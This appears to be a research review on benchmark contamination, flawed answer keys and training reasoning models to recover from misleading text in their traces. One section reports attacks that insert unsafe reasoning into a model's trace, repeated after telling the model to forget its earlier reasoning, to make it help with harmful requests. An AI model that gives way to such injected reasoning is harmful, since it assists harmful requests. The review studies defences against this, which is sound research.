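A common safeguard is to split a benchmark at random, use one half during development, and report the score on the other. Spiesberger and colleagues tested what happens when a model trains on copies or rewritten versions of one half. They used the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, with reasoning traces by Claude Opus 4.5, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. They also tested it on a related benchmark, to see whether any improvement went further. These are some of the accuracy scores, in per cent:

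| Benchmark | Training examples | Half used in training | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (murder mysteries) | None | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact copies | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Same logic, new story | 85.8 | 86.2 | 29.3 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | None | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact copies | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Paraphrases | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP (Python exercises) | None | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
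| | Exact copies | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Rewritten exercises | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

When the training data contains exact copies of MBPP exercises, the held-out half clearly reveals memorisation, as intended. Accuracy rose by 16.6 points on the exercises used in training but by only 2.4 on the held-out ones.

The same safeguard fails with MuSR, because a random split gives both halves the same format and the same way of constructing a mystery. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. A developer who looked only at the unseen half would conclude that the model had become much better at reasoning, when it may have learned to solve this type of puzzle and little else.

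Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that the gains mostly do not carry over to related benchmarks, but their evidence for this is weak. For MuSR, the related benchmark was another set of detective stories, on which Olmo 3 scored 28% when guessing would give about 24%. A model scoring this close to chance could improve considerably at easier mysteries without its score on this test changing. For ZebraLogic, the related benchmark was a set of science questions, which have little to do with logic puzzles. The best match of the three was HumanEval, which consists of Python problems, as MBPP does. Training on rewritten MBPP exercises raised HumanEval accuracy by 11.7 points, more than the 7.2-point gain on the unseen half of MBPP.

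They also trained the model on the most similar examples in Olmo 3's data that were not equivalents, and found little or no benefit. They take this as evidence that similarity alone is not enough. But the data contained no mysteries comparable to MuSR's, so even the closest examples were quite different. Training on newly invented mysteries with different solutions would be a better test. If those raised the score just as much, the gain would come from practice with the format rather than contact with the test questions.

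In another experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues tried to use a realistic amount of soft contamination. From the MBPP search, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples were equivalent to any given exercise. They fine-tuned three base models on 10,000 examples each, including four rewritten versions of each of 125 MuSR mysteries. After ten passes, these models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen mysteries than models trained without the rewritten versions. For Olmo 3, part of that gap arose because the score of the model trained on clean data fell from 57.4% to 51.0% between the fifth and tenth passes.

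The amount of benchmark-like data in the experiment may be realistic for one question but not for a whole benchmark. Murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples, while the searches of Olmo 3's data found none. At the same rate, equivalents of the 257 exercises in MBPP's checked test set would make up about 10% of all training data, unless many examples counted towards several exercises. The experiment shows that a modest share of benchmark-like data can raise a held-out score, but how much it would do so in ordinary training is uncertain.

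Varying the questions is another way to look for narrow learning. *Detecting Generalization Deficits in Large Language and Reasoning Models* reports that the accuracy of reasoning models still fluctuates strongly between versions of a simple problem that share the same structure and difficulty. A benchmark with only one version of each problem can't detect these fluctuations, however carefully its developers split the questions.

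### Questions chosen because models fail them

As models improve, benchmark designers look for questions that the best models cannot answer. This keeps a benchmark difficult, but it also makes mistakes in the answer key more common. When the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, so the question looks hard and stays in the benchmark.

Suppose that a share $b$ of the candidate questions have wrong keys and that a model solves a share $a$ of the valid ones. If it never happens to give the wrong answer in the key, the share of its apparent failures that come from bad questions is

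$$\frac{b}{b+(1-b)(1-a)}.$$

If 5% of the candidate questions have wrong answer keys and a model solves 80% of the valid questions, about 21% of the questions it fails are bad. If it solves 95% of the valid questions, that share is about 51%. Designers therefore need to check the failed questions more thoroughly when the model is better.

Humanity's Last Exam, the test of expert knowledge on which OpenThinker3-7B did slightly worse than its base model, used this kind of selection. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the exam's contributors report that they recorded more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question and rejected any question that leading models could answer. About 13,000 went on to human reviewers, who approved 2,500 for the public exam. If 5% of the attempts came with a wrong answer and all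 of those passed the model check, they would make up 3,500 of the 13,000, or 27%. The true share is unknown, partly because some attempts may have been new versions of the same question.

The reviewers therefore had many mistakes to catch, but they were not required to check every answer fully. FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, later audited the biology and chemistry questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse judged about 29% of the answers incorrect or misleading, and that the original reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question. Scale AI then ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

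A larger audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), approved only 668 of the exam's 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation that accompanies a question, not the answer, so they do not affect the score.

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the text-only questions before and after the revisions. For five of the seven models in their main results, the averages imply that they had changed the question or the answer in about 26% of cases. The same averages give the approximate scores on the remaining questions, shown here in per cent:

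| Model | Unchanged questions | Revised questions, before | Revised questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48 | 19 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 46 | 20 | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 40 | 14 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 36 | 14 | 48 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 24 | 8 | 43 |

Between 30% and 35% of each model's original failures were on questions that Zhai and colleagues later revised. After the revisions, every model did at least as well on these questions as on the unchanged ones, and Grok did much better. Selecting questions that models fail would produce this pattern, because an easy question with a wrong answer key looks hard until someone corrects the key.

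Two other explanations are also plausible, however. The unchanged questions include the uncertain ones, and some of those may still have wrong answers in the key, which would lower scores. Zhai and colleagues also used answers from several leading models as one sign of a mistake, which could have pushed the revised key towards the answers models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, but every author works at Alibaba, whose Qwen models were among those they tested.

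Difficulty filters for training data carry the same risk. For the first version of LIMO, Ye and colleagues kept problems that strong models seldom solved, so each round of filtering could have increased the share of wrong reference answers. For the second version, they required a strong model to reach the reference answer at least once in 32 attempts. This should remove most questions with wrong reference answers, unless the model makes the same mistake as whoever wrote the answer. Ji and colleagues had similar protection in reinforcement learning because they dropped questions their model never solved.

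### What a clean score still leaves out

Contamination usually inflates accuracy, and wrong answer keys lower it. Fixing both still wouldn't show a developer how well a model recovers when someone interferes with its reasoning, because even a clean benchmark only measures how often the model reaches the right answer without interference.

A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Let $a$ be a model's solo accuracy, $R$ its recoverability, and $d$ the share of tasks in which a distraction enters its trace. If distractions never help and the model recovers equally often on every question it can solve, its overall success rate is

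$$P=a\,[1-d(1-R)].$$

AM-Thinking-32B has a solo accuracy of 82.6% and recovers 33.4% of the time. QwQ-32B is slightly less accurate, at 80.5%, but recovers 79.7% of the time. AM-Thinking-32B is the better choice without distractions, but QwQ-32B succeeds more often once distractions occur in more than about 5% of tasks.

Accuracy can still outweigh recovery when the difference in accuracy is large. Qwen3-1.7B has a solo accuracy of 59.9% and recovers 98.4% of the time, but it would overtake AM-Thinking-32B only if distractions occurred in more than about 42% of tasks. These break-even points are only illustrative, because the recovery rates come from 200 questions that every model found easy, and most text from tools is probably less disruptive than Li and Goyal's distractions.

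Contamination could also affect recovery tests, because a model that remembers the answer to a question can give it after a distraction without repeating the reasoning. Li and Goyal used public benchmarks and selected questions that all 15 models solved every time, so some of those questions may well have been in the training data. This would make models look more robust than they are. It can't explain why AM-Thinking-32B recovers so rarely, but it might account for part of the success of models that recover well. Repeating the test on newly written questions would show how much of that success depends on remembered answers.

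### What developers could report

Alongside accuracy, a developer could publish recovery rates broken down by where the distraction enters the trace. An overall rate can hide a serious weakness, such as R1-Qwen-32B's poor recovery when the distraction comes first. A search assistant may receive a document before it has reasoned much, so someone choosing a model for one needs the recovery rate for early distractions.

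The report should also include the range of results across several training runs and neighbouring checkpoints. If five runs with the same data reach similar accuracy but recover between 30% and 80% of the time, the data recipe does not reliably produce a robust model, even if the released checkpoint is robust. The released checkpoint's result still matters most to its users, because they will never run the others.

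Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting accuracy alongside the number of duplicates that the filters found and results on a related benchmark where the model scores well above chance. Their own experiments support the second recommendation. They also recommend continually refreshed benchmarks, because a fixed set of questions has more time to spread through training data.

Some tests should have no influence on the choice of data. Guha and colleagues withheld four benchmarks for this purpose, and one revealed a small loss. However, all four measured solo accuracy, so even this careful procedure could not detect poor recovery.

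Benchmark designers have also kept questions private. Humanity's Last Exam has a private set for checking whether models have overfitted to the public one. Zhang and colleagues withheld GSM1k at first and promised to release it by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95%. To test closed models, they had to send the questions to the companies that run them, so they held back a few extra problems in case the rest leaked.

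Keeping test questions secret is difficult because a developer has to know what they are to remove them from the training data. The Olmo team searched its training data for matches with every benchmark in its evaluation collection, including the benchmarks' training portions, because it used some of those portions for testing. A developer could have one group hold the secret questions and remove any matches from the training data, while another group chooses the filters before seeing the questions or the scores.

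A withheld test, including a recovery test, loses its value if developers use it repeatedly to choose between models. Li and Goyal's distractions all begin with the same phrase and then turn to another question, so a model could learn to ignore that pattern without getting better at handling a wrong step or a misleading search result. A developer that selects or trains models using one kind of distraction should therefore keep a different kind for the final test.

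## Training models to recover, and what it costs

Developers can also train a fragile model to recover. Li and Goyal did this with the weak students from their teacher experiment, the models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters that had learned from AM-Thinking-32B. After 400 updates, SFT was no longer improving either their benchmark scores or their recoverability. They then switched to reinforcement learning on about 8,000 mathematics questions. For comparison, they also continued SFT to update 500.

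### Rewarding final answers

They used GRPO, which scores each of a model's $G$ attempts at a question $x$ against the group's average. If $A_i$ is the score of attempt $y_i$, training adjusts the parameters to lower

$$L(\theta)=-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}A_i\,\log p_\theta(y_i\mid x),$$

with a limit on how far one update can move the model. The updated model then writes new attempts, and the process repeats. SFT also works on log-probabilities, but it uses a teacher's text and makes all of it more probable. GRPO uses the model's own text, and makes the wrong attempts less probable as well as the right ones more so.

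Recoverability rose by 15.3–28.9%, accuracy on MATH-500 by 5.4–7.6%, and guidability by 8.3–8.7%. The gap between these students and those of QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B disappeared.

Li and Goyal don't say whether these gains are percentage points or relative increases. For a model that recovers 30% of the time, a gain of 28.9 points would mean 58.9%, while a relative gain of 28.9% would mean 38.7%. Points seem more likely because guidability is usually low in mathematics. A relative gain of 8% on a score of 20% would be less than 2 points, which hardly fits their description of the improvement as "noticeable".

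The comparison with longer SFT is also a little unequal. GRPO generates several new attempts at every question, so it uses far more compute per update than SFT on existing traces. The experiment shows that more of the same SFT didn't help, but it doesn't show that RL is the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

### Why did recovery improve?

Li and Goyal hypothesise that RL exposes a model to noisy traces and works by "explicitly rewarding successful recoveries". "Explicitly" is too strong, because the reward depends only on the final answer. An attempt that corrects a mistake gets the same reward as one that never made a mistake. If attempts without mistakes succeed more often, RL may mostly teach the model to avoid mistakes, leaving it less practice at correcting them. Li and colleagues, who developed a method for training recovery specifically, call self-correction an "incidental byproduct"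 of rewarding correct answers.

Other explanations fit the result too. The students may have benefited from training on their own text, whether or not it contained recoveries. RL may also have changed the length of their traces, and with it the length of the distractions. No experiment separates these causes. A possible test is to run RL but discard every attempt that contains a corrected mistake. If recovery still improved, rewarded corrections could not be the main reason.

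RL certainly doesn't guarantee good recovery. AM-Thinking-32B itself went through RL after SFT and still recovers poorly.

In *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) present a more direct challenge. They trained R1-Qwen-1.5B with ordinary RL on 2,147 medium-difficulty questions from the DeepScaleR dataset. When the trained model had to continue from the first 30% of a wrong attempt, its accuracy fell by 16.9 points, compared with 12.0 points for the model before this training.

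Yet other developers used RL on the same dataset to train DeepScaleR-1.5B from the same base model, and it recovers from Li and Goyal's distractions much better than the base model does. Perhaps RL helps a model return to its problem after an unrelated question, but doesn't help it notice a wrong step in its work on that problem. The training runs also differed, since Kim and colleagues used only part of the dataset.

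Li and Goyal did not apply RL to the models they trained on LIMO data, so it is unknown whether RL would reduce the wide variation between those checkpoints. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026) give some reason to hope so in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*. They fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics traces with realistic errors added in 360 different ways, and once on clean traces. After SFT, accuracy was 43.6% with clean traces and averaged 13.8% when every trace was corrupted. After GRPO, it was about 60% in both cases, and accuracy before RL was almost uncorrelated with accuracy afterwards.

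Strangely, the model did even better when SFT used just eight three-line traces with wrong sums, reaching 69.3% after RL. Without SFT, it reached only 35.0% after RL. Misra and colleagues conclude that the model mainly learns the format of an answer from SFT and the reasoning from RL.

If that is right, the choice of SFT data matters less when developers follow SFT with a lot of RL. But these scores count a question as solved if either of two attempts succeeds, and nobody inserted text into the traces, so models that all score 60% could still differ widely in recoverability. Researchers could test this by starting RL from several LIMO checkpoints with equal accuracy but unequal recoverability and checking whether the recovery rates converge.

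### Starting from the model's own mistakes

A model can't practise recovering from mistakes it hardly ever makes. If it solves a question 95% of the time, 44% of groups of 16 attempts contain no wrong answer at all, and GRPO learns nothing from them. More generally, a question that the model solves with probability $p$ affects training in proportion to

$$\sqrt{p(1-p)},$$

which is 0.22 at 95% accuracy and reaches its maximum of 0.5 at 50%.

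Failure-prefix conditioning, which Kim and colleagues introduced in January 2026, makes easy questions useful again by starting the model partway through a wrong attempt. They had R1-Qwen-1.5B answer each of 7,500 training questions 128 times and selected the 2,147 it got right 121 to 127 times. For each of these, they took one wrong attempt and made nine beginnings from it, ranging from the first 10% to the first 90% of its length. They had the model continue 32 times from each beginning and kept the one from which it succeeded closest to half the time. During RL, the model started from that beginning and got a reward if it reached the right answer.

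Training for recovery didn't lower accuracy on problems with no inserted text. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 44.5%. Ordinary RL training on the same 2,147 questions gave 40.7%, and training on an equal number of medium-difficulty questions gave 44.0%.

To test recovery, Kim and colleagues chose the 131 questions from MATH-500 on which each of five models had given at least one right and one wrong answer. Each model then continued from the start of one of its own wrong attempts, and separately from the start of a correct one. These are the accuracy scores, in per cent, when the beginning was 30% of the attempt:

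| Training of R1-Qwen-1.5B | No beginning given | Wrong beginning | Correct beginning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 |
| Ordinary RL, same easy questions | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 |
| Ordinary RL, medium questions | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 |
| RL from wrong beginnings, cut for 50% accuracy | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 |
| RL from wrong beginnings, cut at half length | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 |

The training made the model better at recovering from wrong beginnings and worse at using correct ones. Kim and colleagues call this a "mild trade-off", but whether it is worthwhile depends on how often the beginnings are wrong. Compared with the untrained model, the version cut for 50% accuracy gains 8.6 points after a wrong beginning and loses 4.8 after a correct one, so it does better overall only if more than about 36% of beginnings are wrong. A model that mostly receives sound help from a stronger one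 might do better without this training.

The gain in recovery may also be partly an artefact, because each model continued from its own mistakes, and those of the newly trained models may be easier to recover from. Having every model continue from the same mistakes would settle this. The experiment covers only one small model and one subject.

The method takes a lot of computing. Finding the rare mistakes used 3.3 billion tokens, though sampling more selectively would reduce this to about 0.6 billion. Choosing where to cut the mistaken attempts used another 1.9 billion. Developers can skip that step by cutting every attempt halfway, which gave almost the same benchmark average, 44.3%. Surprisingly, adding the 2,898 training questions that the model found harder lowered the average to 42.3%, so this kind of training may not combine easily with the rest of a developer's data.

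Aiming for 50% accuracy also avoids the opposite problem, inserted mistakes so misleading that every attempt fails. If a model recovers once in 50 attempts, 85% of groups of eight contain no success, and again there is nothing to learn from. Li and colleagues met this problem when they had a model both insert errors into correct traces and recover from them. They showed the model the correct and corrupted passages side by side, had it write a short repair, and then trained it to produce that repair when it saw only the corrupted version. Repairs by GPT-5 were less suitable because the model being trained assigned them much lower probability than its own. The method improved recovery in all four models they tried.

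### Using a weaker model's mistakes

*DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, May 2026) collects mistakes with fewer resources. A model with 1.5 billion parameters answers each training question eight times. Larger models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, then start from its wrong answers and have to recover.

The method adjusts the length of each beginning as the learner improves. If $\rho$ is the fraction of the wrong attempt that the learner sees, and $a$ is the share of its 16 continuations that reach the right answer, the next fraction is

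$$\rho_{\text{new}}=\rho+0.2\,(a-0.75),$$

kept between 0 and 0.5. When all 16 continuations succeed, the learner sees another 5% of the wrong attempt next time. When only eight succeed, it sees 5% less.

One question, framed as a problem about the number of students in a school, asks for the sum of all numbers between 150 and 200 that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 6. The weak model tries values one by one, wrongly places 103 in the range, and ends up with only 193 and 199, for a total of 392. The learner starts again from the remainder condition, finds all nine numbers from 151 to 199, and gets the correct total of 1,575.

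On four mathematics benchmarks and one of general reasoning, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 42.2% with this method and 39.6% with ordinary GRPO. The larger model averaged 44.9% with this method and 43.0% with GRPO. Adjusting how much of the wrong attempt to use for each question also helped. The smaller model improved on its untrained version by 15.6 points with this adjustment, and by 13.5 points when training always used the first fifth of the attempt.

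Xu and colleagues also tried using the learner's own mistakes from before RL. These disrupted the learner more at first, but by the last 200 of 1,200 updates they lowered its accuracy by only 2.2 points, compared with 3.9 for the weak model's mistakes. With the learner's own mistakes, the final benchmark average was 40.7%, compared with 42.2% for the weak model's. Random tokens gave 40.5%, so the content of the mistakes may matter less than one would expect. But the comparison isn't quite fair to failure-prefix conditioning, because Kim and colleagues collected fresh mistakes partway through training and gained another half point.

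The main drawback is that the learner's responses grew to an average of 1,843 tokens during training, compared with 974 under GRPO. Each update took 37% longer, and any extra length would also make the model more expensive for users to run.

Recovery training also helped in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. There, the learner takes over after a weaker model has already acted, so it must deal with the consequences of those actions as well as the faulty plan. In environments it had not trained on, the learner completed 88.1% of tasks, compared with 79.9% after ordinary GRPO.

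Xu and colleagues' main results are for ordinary task performance, so they are better evidence that practising recovery improves capability than that it improves robustness. Their best evidence of recovery is that wrong beginnings did less damage as training went on, but the model had practised on the same kind of beginnings.

Recovery training can use SFT instead of RL. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes training on examples that pair a failed line of reasoning with a command to go back to an earlier step. When the model gives this command while solving a Sudoku, the software deletes the failed steps and inserts a short note on what went wrong. This could make recovery easier because the misleading text is gone, but only if the model recognises that it should go back.

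### Overriding unsafe reasoning

Outside text in a trace can also make a model less safe. In *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted the first 200 words of an unsafe model's reasoning into other models' traces for harmful requests. R1-Llama-8B's share of safe responses fell from 57.8% to 45.1%.

RECAP, a method from October 2025, uses RL to train models to override inserted reasoning that leads towards an inappropriate response. The inserted reasoning leads towards helping with harmful requests and unnecessarily refusing harmless ones. The model gets a high reward only if its final response is appropriate, so it has to depart from the inserted reasoning to earn one. The training data contained 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless ones and 3,000 mathematics questions, which had no inserted reasoning.

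These are the results for R1-Llama-8B, in per cent, averaged over three runs. The ordinary RL used the same requests and questions.

| Test | Before training | Ordinary RL | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety on harmful requests | 57.8 | 96.8 | 99.7 |
| The same, with unsafe reasoning inserted | 45.1 | 79.2 | 98.7 |
| Safety on disguised harmful requests | 24.4 | 72.9 | 88.8 |
| Helpfulness on harmless requests | 90.4 | 78.0 | 91.9 |
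| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 81.0 | 82.2 | 83.6 |

The gains carry over to prompts without inserted reasoning, most clearly when the request is disguised, for instance as role-play. On disguised requests, RECAP beat ordinary RL by 15.9 points with the smaller model and by 14.1 points with a 14-billion-parameter model. On plain harmful requests there was little room to improve, and the larger model scored 99.0% with either method. RECAP also avoided the loss of helpfulness that ordinary RL caused in the smaller model.

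An attacker who fails once can try again, so Peng and colleagues told each model to forget its earlier reasoning and inserted the unsafe text a second and third time. The safety score of the model trained to recover fell from 98.7% to 97.4%, while that of the model trained with ordinary RL fell from 79.2% to 69.7%.

Peng and colleagues got the best balance of safety and helpfulness by inserting text for half of the requests. When they inserted unsafe reasoning for every harmful request, safety fell below the level they got with smaller shares, probably because the model was never trained to start safely by itself. Inserting 700 words instead of 500 also reduced both safety and helpfulness.

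RECAP slightly raised mathematics scores, but those scores measure how well a model reasons alone. A model that has learned to reject unsafe reasoning won't necessarily return to an algebra problem after a passage about carbon dating.

### Choosing teachers and checkpoints by recoverability

Developers who don't want to change their training can still measure recovery before choosing a model. Li and Goyal suggest using their tests to select both teachers and checkpoints. The tests would have caught the weakness that AM-Thinking-32B passed on to its students, which didn't show in its benchmark score.

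The recoverability test requires fairly few samples. With 200 questions and five positions, it takes 1,000 continuations per model, whereas sampling eight answers to each of Li and Goyal's 1,507 mathematics questions takes 12,056. A developer who already runs the benchmarks could add the test by generating about a twelfth as many additional samples.

Selecting among checkpoints is most useful when they differ widely, as the ones from small datasets did, but the result can't be better than the best checkpoint available. In Li and Goyal's filtering experiment, even the best checkpoints recovered only about half the time, so a developer who wanted a robust model would need to change the training as well.

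A teacher that recovers well may still write traces that its student can't use. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) test this by giving a student 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct trace and checking whether it can finish. They call this "prefix recovery", but the trace contains no known error to recover from, so the test is closer to one of guidability. On 1,000 traces, a student with 0.6 billion parameters succeeded 71.0% of the time, and one with 4 billion succeeded 91.9% of the time. They propose using the measure to help decide when a more resource-intensive form of distillation is worthwhile. Filtering traces by this measure would favour text that the student can easily follow, which might give it even less practice at rejecting bad text.

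### Resisting outside text and using it

Selecting or training models for recoverability could reward a shortcut. The inserted text in Li and Goyal's recoverability test is never useful, so a model could get an almost perfect score by ignoring all inserted text and starting again from the question. It would then also ignore a relevant search result or a person's correction.

The guidability test would expose such a model. The model rarely solves those questions alone, so ignoring the guide's reasoning would leave it with a very low score. Developers should therefore report recoverability and guidability together, along with how often the guide's text already contains the answer.

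A model can get better at recovering from wrong text (recoverability) without getting worse at using correct text (guidability). Among the ten models tested on both in Li and Goyal's mathematics tests, the rank correlation between the two scores on the shared questions is −0.18, too weak in so small a group to indicate a trade-off. In their RL experiment, both scores rose. Even the models that Kim and colleagues trained only on wrong beginnings gained about 12 points from correct ones, so they had not learned to ignore every beginning they were given.

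Kim and colleagues test models on the same questions with both wrong and correct beginnings, which makes theirs a better test of judgement than either of Li and Goyal's tests alone. A model that ignores outside text would score the same with a wrong beginning, a correct one or none. A model that trusts any beginning would do very well with correct ones and very badly with wrong ones. The ideal model would lose little from wrong beginnings and gain a lot from correct ones.

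The same pairing would be valuable for safety. Before any extra training, R1-Llama-8B gave safe responses to 71.2% of harmful requests when it continued from a safer model's reasoning, up from 57.8% on its own. An overseer who edits a trace relies on the model to continue from the edited reasoning in this way. RECAP's main results show that the trained model overrides unsafe reasoning, but not whether it still follows corrections.

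Training on correct beginnings does not look like a good way to preserve this willingness. Xu and colleagues found that it lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's benchmark average to 36.6%, three points below the average with ordinary GRPO. Peng and colleagues also found that inserting safe reasoning during training gave worse safety scores than inserting nothing. Their explanation is that the model can earn the reward by following the safe text, without learning to correct anything.

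Training on both wrong and correct inserted text may work better. *CoEvoke* (2026) describes a way to collect training examples from teams of models. Its software sometimes corrupts an input and sometimes supplies a hint, and it blocks hints that match known patterns for giving away the answer. For a single reasoning model, developers could mix wrong and correct beginnings in the same RL run. The model would then have to learn to tell good reasoning from bad to earn the most reward, because always following the inserted text or always ignoring it would earn less.
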